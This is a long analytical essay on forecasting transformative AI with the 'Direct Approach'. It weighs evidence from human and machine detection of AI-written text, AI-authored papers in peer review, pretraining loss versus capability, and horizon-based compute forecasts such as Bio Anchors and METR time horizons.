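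Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, tested readers with a game. Each ten-sentence passage began with human writing, and in most passages a language model took over at some point. The 241 players, all students, saw one sentence at a time and tried to stop at the first machine-written one. They earned five points for stopping at the exact sentence, one point fewer for each sentence of delay, and nothing for stopping too early. Over 21,646 rounds, players found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, against 10% by chance. Some of the delay was probably due to inattention, since players averaged only 2.75 points even when the passage switched to an unrelated news article, which ought to be obvious.

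One comparison in the game tests whether a lower loss makes text harder to recognise. Dugan and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL further on recipes, which cut its loss on unseen recipes by 0.63 nats per token. The entropy of recipes stayed the same, so the KL divergence fell by the same amount. If the slowdown were constant, players should have needed at least 40% more text to recognise the improved model. Instead, they scored slightly higher against it (2.18 points, compared with 2.00).

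The test is imperfect because the model did not sample from its full distribution. At each step it could choose only from the most likely tokens that together made up 40% of the probability, and its loss doesn't describe text produced that way. Players found text from a model with 117 million parameters easier to detect than text from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. But a follow-up found no significant difference between GPT-2 XL and GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. Dugan and colleagues suspect that distinguishing between strong models with this game requires far more data.

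### A slowdown factor for GPT-2

The students' results in the 2019 experiment allow a rough estimate of the slowdown factor. The best passages to use are those that GPT-2 wrote from its full distribution. The students judged 71% of these correctly at 192 tokens. If evidence builds up steadily in small amounts, readers with that accuracy would need about 550 tokens on average to reach 90% confidence.

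Ippolito and colleagues did not measure the KL divergence, so it has to come from the scaling law. With the refitted constants, the penalty for GPT-2 Large's size is 0.39 nats. OpenAI never released the training text, but if it came to 10 billion tokens, the data penalty adds 0.46 nats, for a total of 0.85. Then

slowdown ≈ 550 × 0.85 / 1.76 ≈ 270

A student who got 85% of such passages right would need only about 157 tokens, which gives a slowdown factor of 76. The factor is infinite for the crowd workers because they were guessing.

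These figures are fragile. The 550 tokens are an extrapolation, because the students as a group never came near 90% accuracy. The scaling law describes another company's models, trained on different text. Leaving out just the data penalty lowers the estimate from 270 to about 120. At a KL divergence of 0.85, the ideal judge would need only two tokens, which is too few for the formula to be reliable.

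### Detectors as stand-ins for the ideal judge

A program trained to separate human from machine text offers a rough check on the ideal judge. For each way of choosing GPT-2's tokens, Ippolito and colleagues trained a classifier on about 200,000 human passages and as many by GPT-2. The classifiers were based on BERT, a language model suited to labelling text. The table compares their accuracy with the students' at 192 tokens. The last column is a new calculation from the two accuracies, again assuming that evidence builds up steadily.

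| How GPT-2 chose each token | Students correct | BERT correct | Text students needed, relative to BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its full distribution | 71% | 79% | 2.1 times as much |
| From the likeliest tokens, up to 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% | 1.4 |
| From the 40 likeliest tokens | 64% | 88% | 11 |

On text from the full distribution, the students were about twice as slow as BERT and 270 times slower than the ideal judge. By the same calculation, BERT was about 125 times slower than the ideal judge. Either BERT missed nearly all of the evidence or the scaling law greatly overstates how much there was, and the experiment doesn't provide enough information to tell which.

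The ratio also changes from 1.4 to 11 with the same readers, model and length. A model restricted to its 40 most likely tokens avoids the strange word choices that people notice, but it overuses common words, which a program can easily count. The restriction helps the ideal judge even more, because a single token from outside the list of 40 proves that a person wrote the passage, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The exact ratios are uncertain because the students made only 74 to 87 judgements of machine text for each row.

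The classifier's results support one part of the Direct Approach, the assumption that evidence accumulates steadily as a text gets longer. On text from the first two rows, but without the opening human token those passages had, its accuracy rose from about 55% for the shortest excerpts, of two tokens, to about 81% at 192 tokens. If evidence accumulates steadily, the accuracy at 192 tokens implies 54% at two tokens.

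Unlike the ideal judge, practical detectors must work without information about which model wrote the text. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) therefore treats machine text as a mixture of many models' distributions. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) gives a version of Wald's test that doesn't require a text's probability under either the human or the machine distribution. A program scores texts from the same source one at a time, places imaginary bets on the scores, and labels the source a machine once its winnings pass a limit. The expected number of texts this takes has an upper bound, which shrinks as the average winnings grow. Barnett and Besiroglu's experiment could use such a program as its fast judge, but the slowdown it measured would then be relative to that program.

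### Conversations with chat models

Most later experiments use chat models. Developers train these further after pretraining to make them helpful or agreeable, which moves their writing away from human text. Their pretraining loss therefore no longer gives the KL divergence, so the slowdown formula can't be applied. The experiments can still compare judges on the same texts.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, with a median of eight messages. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its instructions described a character to play. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, they did so 36% of the time without those instructions, and models also passed as human in 15-minute conversations. GPT-4.5's pretraining was the same with and without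 the character instructions, so a method that starts from pretraining loss would assign the same k-performance to both.

A rate of 73% also means that judges were wrong far more often than if they had guessed at random. No slowdown factor can describe such judges, because they misread most of the evidence and more text would only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 pairs of transcripts from these tests to automatic judges. GPTZero, a commercial detector, picked out the human conversation 89.4% of the time. The people who had held the conversations were right 54.6% of the time overall, which implies they needed about 120 times as much text as GPTZero. Against models that had not been given a character to play, people were right 68.5% of the time and needed only about seven times as much text. Against models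 that had, they scored 39.9%, which is below chance, so the ratio has no meaning.

Longer conversations did not reliably help any of the judges Hager and colleagues examined, although there were few of the longest ones. GPTZero also fell short of an ideal judge on ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. Its accuracy dropped to 59%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

Other Turing tests have had different results, which depend on the judges' knowledge as well as the model's ability. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish, but also describes a test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not describe embodied experience convincingly.

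### Experienced readers and novices

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports the largest differences between readers. It collected judgements on 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half written by people and half by language models. On the first 60, four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written. Five readers who often used them for writing flagged 93% of the machine articles and 4% of the human ones. These five had no training or feedback, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

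Both groups read the same articles, so their scores can be compared without knowing the KL divergence. Even allowing for sampling error, the novices would need at least roughly 50 times as much text as the experienced readers to recognise machine text. With the refitted scaling law, a 50-fold difference in the slowdown changes the required compute by about 9.5 orders of magnitude.

The experienced readers looked for overused words such as "crucial" and "vibrant", formulaic structure, and vague, optimistic endings. These cues don't always work on a new model. One reader caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles and all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, OpenAI's reasoning model. This reader had relied too heavily on signs of informality. The other four still caught at least 90% of o1-pro's articles.

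Readers can also learn to recognise machine text, at least under some conditions. In Dugan and colleagues' game, players who received a guide and earned course credit for points improved with practice, while those who earned credit only for taking part did not. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), a study of 254 Czech speakers, reports that immediate feedback helped participants tell GPT-4o's texts from human ones. By contrast, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) found that feedback made no difference when people judged professional self-descriptions. Perhaps those texts contained too few cues to learn from.

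Readers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy when they get no feedback. The Czech readers who got no feedback made most of their mistakes when they felt surest, and Russell and colleagues' novices rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 while doing little better than chance. An experiment that simply told readers to stop when they were 90% sure would therefore measure overconfidence as much as speed. Barnett and Besiroglu's reward for calibration and their plan to use well-practised volunteers are both essential.

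### Scientific text

For scientific writing, readers' accuracy has ranged from chance to 90%. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader judged 120 introductions to research articles, some written by humans and some by Claude, without knowing the proportions, and was right about 108. A reader that accurate after a whole text could, on average, have stopped about halfway through with 90% confidence. Claude's k-performance for this reader was therefore about half an introduction, far short of a paper.

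Experts did less well with physics research proposals. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four experts correctly identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human ones, which suggests a k-performance of nearly two proposals. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 classified all 32 proposals correctly. If the threshold were the length of one proposal, the AI-written proposals would pass when judged by the human experts but fail when judged by the AI models.

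*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews studies of how well readers recognise machine text. In one, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In another, eight experienced reviewers struggled to tell real abstracts on shoulder and elbow surgery from generated ones. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a similar result for peer reviewers in human–computer interaction, whose accuracy on abstracts was not significantly above chance.

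Abstracts are short, which explains part of the difference, but knowing a subject evidently doesn't make someone quick to recognise machine text about it. Barnett and Besiroglu's "trained human expert" could be an expert in the science or in how language models write, and the two kinds of expert would give very different slowdown factors. These studies also measure only whether readers can tell if a person or a machine wrote a text. The next section covers whether AI-written papers can get through peer review.

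### A constant factor and the polled range

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether the slowdown stays constant as models improve. Across its experiments, 3,824 people compared pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues measured the judges' sensitivity, which is zero for guessing and higher the better they tell the two sources apart. They also trained a simple classifier on features such as length, typing errors and punctuation to estimate how much information the answers contained.

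| | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| People's sensitivity when asked to find the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People's sensitivity when asked to find the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 92.5% |

The amount of evidence a judge uses grows with the square of sensitivity. By that measure, the evidence available to the classifier fell by about half between the two models, while the evidence people used fell by 68% when they looked for the AI answer and 94% when they looked for the human one. People's slowdown relative to the classifier therefore rose about 1.4-fold in the first task and nearly eightfold in the second. The smaller increase is well within the margin of error, but the larger one is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5 reached a sensitivity of about 2 when judging answers from the same model, so people were missing cues that another reader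 could use.

This fits the earlier suggestion that human judges fall further behind as developers remove conspicuous flaws. If the smaller increase is accurate, the refit's elasticity would fall from 5.6 to about 3.8. Two chat models and a handful of text features are far too little to establish such a trend, but even a weak trend would matter because the forecast covers many orders of magnitude.

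These experiments are reasonably consistent with the polled range of about 10 to 290. The GPT-2 estimates for trained students, 76 to 270, fall toward the upper end of it. The comparisons with BERT, from 1.4 to 11, are lower limits, because the ideal judge is at least as fast as any detector. Novices who do no better than chance fall outside any finite range.

The experiments show that much of the spread in that range comes from real differences between readers, kinds of text and even the wording of the question, so better measurement would not shrink it to a single constant. A forecaster therefore has to choose the judge before choosing the slowdown factor. If the judge is a practised reader with feedback, as Barnett and Besiroglu intended, the evidence favours a lower slowdown factor than for ordinary readers, and so a higher compute requirement for the same k.

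## What existing AI systems show about the threshold

Existing AI systems provide a check on the threshold that doesn't require guessing k. If a system has done a task with less compute than the Direct Approach's upper bound for that task, the bound holds, and the gap shows how loose it is.

### Programs that win and programs that play like people

Games are the simplest place to look. In 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu proposed back-testing the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go. Nobody had tested it empirically at that point, and nobody appears to have published the comparison since. The comparison would require a scaling law for predicting human moves, an estimate of how unpredictable those moves are, and timings of how long strong players take to recognise a machine.

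The compute that game programs used is better known, but it depends more on the method than on the game. A program can play perfect tic-tac-toe without training by checking the 5,478 positions that can arise. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching up to 200 million positions a second and judging them with rules that people had largely designed. Almost all of its computation took place during play, so there is little training compute to compare with a bound on training compute.

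Go offers a better test because the strongest programs learned to play it. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in 2017 entirely on games against itself, and estimates for its longest training run range from about 10^23 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That run ended far above human level. A smaller version needed only 36 hours of training to overtake the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. In 2019, David Wu's program KataGo surpassed a leading open Go program with about a fiftieth of that program's computation. A back-test should therefore use the least compute that produces professional-level play. Using AlphaGo Zero's full run as the benchmark could make a valid bound look too low.

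DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on the games of human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. Similarly, in 2020 McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a chess program, Maia, on the games of ordinary online players, and it chose the same move as a human about half the time. Stockfish, a much stronger program, matched the human move at most around 40% of the time.

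A program can fail the threshold by playing better than the people it is meant to match. Suppose grandmasters make a recognisable mistake once in 50 moves, and a program never does but otherwise plays exactly as they do. Each move without a mistake adds 0.02 nats of evidence that the player is the program, so the ideal judge reaches 90% confidence after about 109 moves. If the required k is 250 moves, the program fails.

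A model trained only to imitate people can outperform them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models on games by chess players rated no higher than 1,000, and one model played at about 1,500 when it chose its most likely moves. Different players make different mistakes, so the most likely move is often better than a typical player's. Choosing moves this way makes the model less like any one human player, which would count as a shortcoming under the Direct Approach.

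These examples suggest that the bound for games is loose, but they don't show how loose. Games also favour programs that don't imitate, because the rules determine who won, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each result. Most sciences have no comparable way to check results automatically. Mathematics comes closest, since a computer can check a formal proof.

### The largest training runs

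For a paper of 5,600 tokens and a slowdown of 50, the bound is about 3 × 10^31 FLOP with the original scaling law and 2 × 10^29 with the refit. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still the largest training run in Epoch AI's published figures. The refitted bound is more than 400 times larger than that, and the original bound is about 60,000 times larger. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers would reach the refitted bound in under four years and the original in almost seven. With the refit, Grok 4's compute corresponds to a k-performance of about 1,900 tokens, or a third of a paper.

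Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that the figure covers the training that follows pretraining. One participant pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure applies only to "most" models.

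The comparison so far leaves out algorithmic progress. The bounds assume 2022 algorithms, so the compute used in later runs must be converted to effective compute. The table shows the results under Epoch AI's slower and faster estimates of algorithmic progress, counting from March 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues published their scaling law.

| Run | Actual FLOP | Effective FLOP, halving every 8 months | Effective FLOP, tenfold gain a year |
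|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, mid-2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^28 | 1 × 10^30 |
| A Claude model at the 10^26 limit, mid-2026 | 1 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^30 |

At the slower rate, both runs are below even the refitted bound. At the faster rate, both have passed the refitted bound but not reached the original one. So it isn't clear whether developers have already trained a model that meets the paper-length threshold, and the answer depends more on the estimate of algorithmic progress than on the size of any known run.

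The faster rate also includes gains from better training data, which may improve a model's abilities without bringing its text closer to human text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a related reason for caution. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

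### AI-written papers in peer review

Peer review tests whole papers, but reviewers decide whether a paper is good enough to publish, while the Direct Approach's question is whether a person wrote it.

In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The system proposed the hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People supplied the general topic and picked the three papers from a larger set. The organisers had agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. Sakana judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepts a much smaller share of submissions than workshops do.

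Later that year, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a paper by Intology's system Zochi. The paper describes a way to make language models break their rules over several turns of conversation. Intology reported that people prepared the figures, formatted the citations and made minor fixes. The conference was a much harder test than the workshop, but this was still a single paper from a company with an interest in the result. Neither company's success shows how often such systems produce acceptable work.

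By 2026, it had become hard for outsiders to tell how much of a paper or peer review AI had written. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the AAAI AI conference received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Submissions grew while language models' writing was rapidly improving, but that doesn't show how many of the papers the models wrote.

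Reviewers also use language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík 2026) describes an experiment at the ICML conference that randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy allowing limited help. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. However, 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported a use that it prohibited. The two groups' behavior therefore differed less than their rules did, so the experiment can't show whether reviews written without any AI would have led to different decisions.

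A small trial at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* tested whether authors understood their own submissions. In August 2026 one of its editors, Nihar Shah, picked ten submissions that were due for rejection without review and invited their authors to discuss them. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, recounts that he discussed seven of the papers with their authors, and that for three of these the authors could not answer basic questions about their work, such as what a symbol meant. The journal rejected all ten. The sample was tiny and chosen from weak papers, but it shows that a text can have the form of a paper even when its named author doesn't understand it.

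These cases are weak evidence about whether any system has met the paper-length threshold. An informed reader can often recognise a model's writing within part of an introduction, so a system can satisfy reviewers even if its k-performance is well short of the length of a paper. If some reviewers rely on models, acceptance is also not purely a human judgement.

### Research results without human-like text

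The results of autumn 2026 are stronger evidence of research ability than an accepted workshop paper, because mathematicians or computers could check them. In October, OpenAI published papers on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the papers solve their problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. Complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, accompany 42% of the papers. A proof can pass this check without resembling a mathematician's prose. As of 10 October, however, nobody had confirmed that the formal versions of the problems matched the originals. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a program might find by trying many cases, and most of the rest are general proofs.

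Physics has similar examples. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces between particles. OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written version, so the physicists could affirm the result without anyone judging whether its prose resembled a human's. In *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, Linford describes a system that, using an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved a 2008 quantum-computing conjecture by its third day.

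*On mass-produced math* also gives a rough idea of how many tokens k would have to cover if it included hidden work such as notes and false starts. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's results took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or about 180 to 3,600 times the length of an average paper. With the refitted scaling law and a slowdown of 50, a k of one million tokens requires about 10^42 FLOP, some 15 orders of magnitude more than Grok 4 used.

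No developer has trained a model on anything like that scale, even allowing generously for better algorithms. The models can evidently do long research without being indistinguishable from a mathematician throughout it. They can recover from a mistake by trying another approach, and a failed attempt wastes only the tokens it used. For mathematics, a threshold that applies to the working as well as the result therefore greatly overstates the compute required.

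The evidence on the finished paper's length is less decisive. At the faster rate of algorithmic progress, the 2026 models may already have passed the refitted bound for 5,600 tokens, which would make that bound roughly right. At the slower rate, the refitted bound was too high by one or two orders of magnitude. The original bound was too high at either rate. Even if a bound were clearly too high for mathematics, that would be weak evidence about laboratory science, which needs experiments.

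### Research ability without economic transformation

Gross world product has not come close to the 30% rise above its previous peak in Barnett's definition of transformative AI. This may mean that paper length is too low a threshold, because a model can write useful research without transforming the economy. The accepted papers of 2025 give only weak support for this, since the systems that wrote them had probably not reached a k-performance of a whole paper.

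OpenAI's 372 results are a better case. Leech and colleagues put their cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 each, so the obstacle is no longer the price or supply of competent mathematical research. But the results were only two months old by December 2026, and even important theorems usually take years to affect the economy, if they ever do. We therefore can't tell from the lack of growth so far whether the threshold is too low or there is a delay between discovery and use.

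A longer k would not necessarily help. A model that could write a flawless 100-page proof would still not be able to run a factory or a clinical trial. If the problem is the range of tasks a model can do, the forecaster needs more thresholds for different kinds of work. Raising the threshold for papers would only make the forecast date later, without accounting for those other kinds of work.

### Pretraining loss and ability

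The Direct Approach assumes that a model's loss on human text determines what it can do. That was a reasonable simplification in 2022, when most of a language model's abilities came from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers now add extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program or another model rewards its successes. This training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely, whether or not a human would have written them.

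Models can also use more compute when people run them, by writing thousands of tokens of working before answering or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the key step of a proof on each independent attempt. If a checker can recognise the right step, the model has a 63% chance of finding it in 1,000 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 5,000, with no change in its pretraining loss.

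The improvement would barely change average loss, even if it came from pretraining. Suppose human authors always take the right step, and better pretraining raised the model's chance of taking it from one in 1,000 to 63%. That would lower the loss by 6.4 nats over the whole paper, or about 0.0012 nats per token. The paper-length threshold allows a total KL divergence of 0.0157 nats per token, more than ten times as much.

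OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures that show the same separation in real models. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measured on text held out from OpenAI's own code base. He argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and set shared safety limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with Anthropic's losses. The table gives four OpenAI models from his reply, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. The capability score is Anthropic's index. The last column is a new calculation comparing each model's k-performance on this text with GPT-4o's.

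| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | k-performance relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.00 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 1.00 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | at most 1.01 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | at most 1.14 |

The last column depends on the irreducible loss, which OpenAI has not published. The column assumes a value of 0.68 because the company expects its models to enter a range of 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A lower value would bring the figures even closer to 1. The Direct Approach would rank GPT-4.5 as the best of the four and treat o3 as practically the same as GPT-4o, but o3 has by far the highest capability score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

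Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. He still considers it an excellent tool for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Overfeed.news, citing Pachocki's article, reports that written reasoning doesn't lower the measured loss either.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that the company's progress came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The measurements are flawed because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and the held-out sample is small. These flaws could distort the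 trend across generations, but they are less likely to explain the gap in capability between GPT-4o and o3, whose losses are almost identical.

Reinforcement learning initially took little compute to have this effect. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training for o1 used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. It also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. A training total in FLOP now combines two kinds of training with different returns, and the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues describes only pretraining.

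Loss is still relevant, however. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The acceleration coincided with the year's mathematical breakthroughs, and OpenAI says the first of its groundbreaking results came with a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks most other methods harness intelligence that pretraining has already created. If so, reinforcement learning may have produced the proofs only because better pretraining made them possible.

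But the change in k-performance was modest. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, so if the irreducible loss is no higher than 0.68, k-performance on OpenAI's code grew at most 2.9-fold between GPT-4 and the model with a loss of 0.76. In Epoch's staff poll, the 80% interval for the required k spans a factor of 111, which would be far larger than the increase from GPT-4 to groundbreaking mathematics.

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Setting a required k means making that prediction, which is harder if the abilities at a given loss change over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured this change in reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with equal pretraining loss, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier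 of these downloadable models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web text or other training data. He is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' closed models.

If it does, about half of recent progress would have happened with no change in k-performance, and a forecast with a fixed required k would predict transformative AI too late. To compensate, a forecaster could lower the required k each year or count later training as extra effective compute. Counting later training this way breaks the connection to the scaling law, because that training doesn't lower the loss. Lowering k keeps the connection, but the forecaster then has to track what models can do at a given loss, and the forecast depends mostly on those measurements.

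## Forecasts that set the threshold as a length of task

A forecaster who doubts that text imitation tracks ability can instead set the threshold as the length of task a model must be able to learn or complete. The compute estimate is then much less sensitive to errors in the threshold. In the Direct Approach, setting the required k ten times too low makes the compute estimate 400,000 to three million times too low. A tenfold error in the task length usually changes the estimate by a factor of between 10 and a few hundred, although forecasters are often less sure what the length should be.

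### Effective horizon length in Bio Anchors

Cotra's 2020 report estimates how much compute it would take to train a model as capable as the human brain. A central input is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. Epoch AI's 2022 explanation of the report suggests that the horizon for a true-or-false question about a sentence is the length of the sentence. For a model that runs a company, feedback might take years.

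Cotra counts this length in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in a second, or about three or four words of easy text. Training compute is then

compute = FLOP per subjective second × number of samples × effective horizon length

The model's FLOP per subjective second is estimated from the brain's processing power, and the number of training samples comes from scaling laws that relate a network's size to the data it needs. Suppose a model performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and needs 10^14 samples. Training takes 10^30 FLOP if each sample lasts one subjective second and 10^33 if each lasts 1,000. A longer horizon leaves the number of samples unchanged but increases the compute each one requires, so training compute rises in proportion to the horizon, with an elasticity of 1.

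Cotra considered three ranges and gave each a weight:

| Range | Effective horizon length (subjective seconds) | In everyday units | Central compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 10^3 | up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Medium | 10^3 to 10^6 | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 10^6 to 10^9 | 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |

The other 35% went to estimates based on evolution, a human lifetime and the genome, and to the possibility that all of these are too low. The central figures rise about 300-fold for each thousandfold increase in horizon, which implies an elasticity of 0.83. The elasticity may be below 1 because of rounding and because Cotra adjusted each estimate in light of existing machine-learning results.

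The report assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending doubles every two years after 2025. Together, these trends increase affordable effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. A tenfold error in the horizon therefore moves the date by about two and a half years, or about four once spending reaches its cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Raising the required k tenfold moved the Direct Approach's median by 24 years.

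A forecast can still be imprecise when the elasticity is low. The three horizon ranges together span nine orders of magnitude, so the compute required spans about nine as well. Cotra called this the report's largest source of uncertainty.

### Cotra's 2022 update

In August 2022, Cotra moved her personal median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she now had a more specific and somewhat easier task in mind, automating AI research. She had previously expected a transformative model to need to be able to learn new skills from little data, and thought that training this ability might require long horizons. She came to think the ability might be unnecessary, which made short-horizon training more plausible, for example on programming, where feedback is quick.

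Moving from the medium range to the short one cuts the central estimate 300-fold. At the report's original growth rates, that would bring the date forward by about six years. The choice of task could therefore account for much of the change, but Cotra gave other reasons too, including continued progress from scaling.

Later evidence supports her on this point. Language models learn mostly by predicting one token at a time, yet they now complete software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. If training samples had to last as long as the task, the horizon for such work would be about 10^5 seconds, well into the medium range. Developers also use reinforcement learning on longer tasks, but by then the models have already learned most of what they know from short-horizon training.

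### Davidson's model and GATE

Two later forecasts, Tom Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE (2025), start from a compute requirement instead of deriving one from a task. Both follow Bio Anchors in setting that requirement. GATE uses 10^36.5 FLOP for full automation, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41. Because the threshold is already an amount of compute, the elasticity is 1 by definition. The range still includes the uncertainty about the task. Eight orders of magnitude of compute correspond to eight orders of magnitude of horizon length in Bio Anchors, but to only a 17-fold to 27-fold disagreement about k in the Direct Approach.

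Both models add a feedback loop that Bio Anchors lacks. They divide work into many tasks and set a second, earlier threshold for partial automation. In Davidson's model, this threshold is AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their share of economic output in 2020. Such AI speeds up research on software and chips, which shortens the time to full automation. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for full automation and a median of 3.6 years between the two thresholds.

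Because of this loop, the date depends less on the requirement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that GATE's median settings give 2034. The Direct Approach notebook, run with the original scaling law, has a similar median requirement but a median date 20 years later. When a reader tried Barnett's central range of requirements in Davidson's model, the date moved by only about three years for each tenfold change in the requirement.

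### Time horizons and reliability

The most influential recent forecasts use time horizons, which METR measures mainly on software and research tasks. METR first estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

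Here t is the human working time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon describes the tasks a trained model can complete, while effective horizon length describes how long feedback takes to arrive during training. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so the time horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended.

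The forecaster has to choose a success rate as well as a length. If a model's 80% horizon is one fifth of its 50% horizon, the same curve puts its 99% horizon at about 1/207 of the 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of 27 hours then corresponds to about 5.4 hours at 80% and eight minutes at 99%.

The eight-minute figure is only an extrapolation. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit high and low success rates separately. A model that improves on very long tasks can even have a lower 80% horizon as a result. Measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Yet some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Nobody can currently measure how far models are from the threshold for that work.

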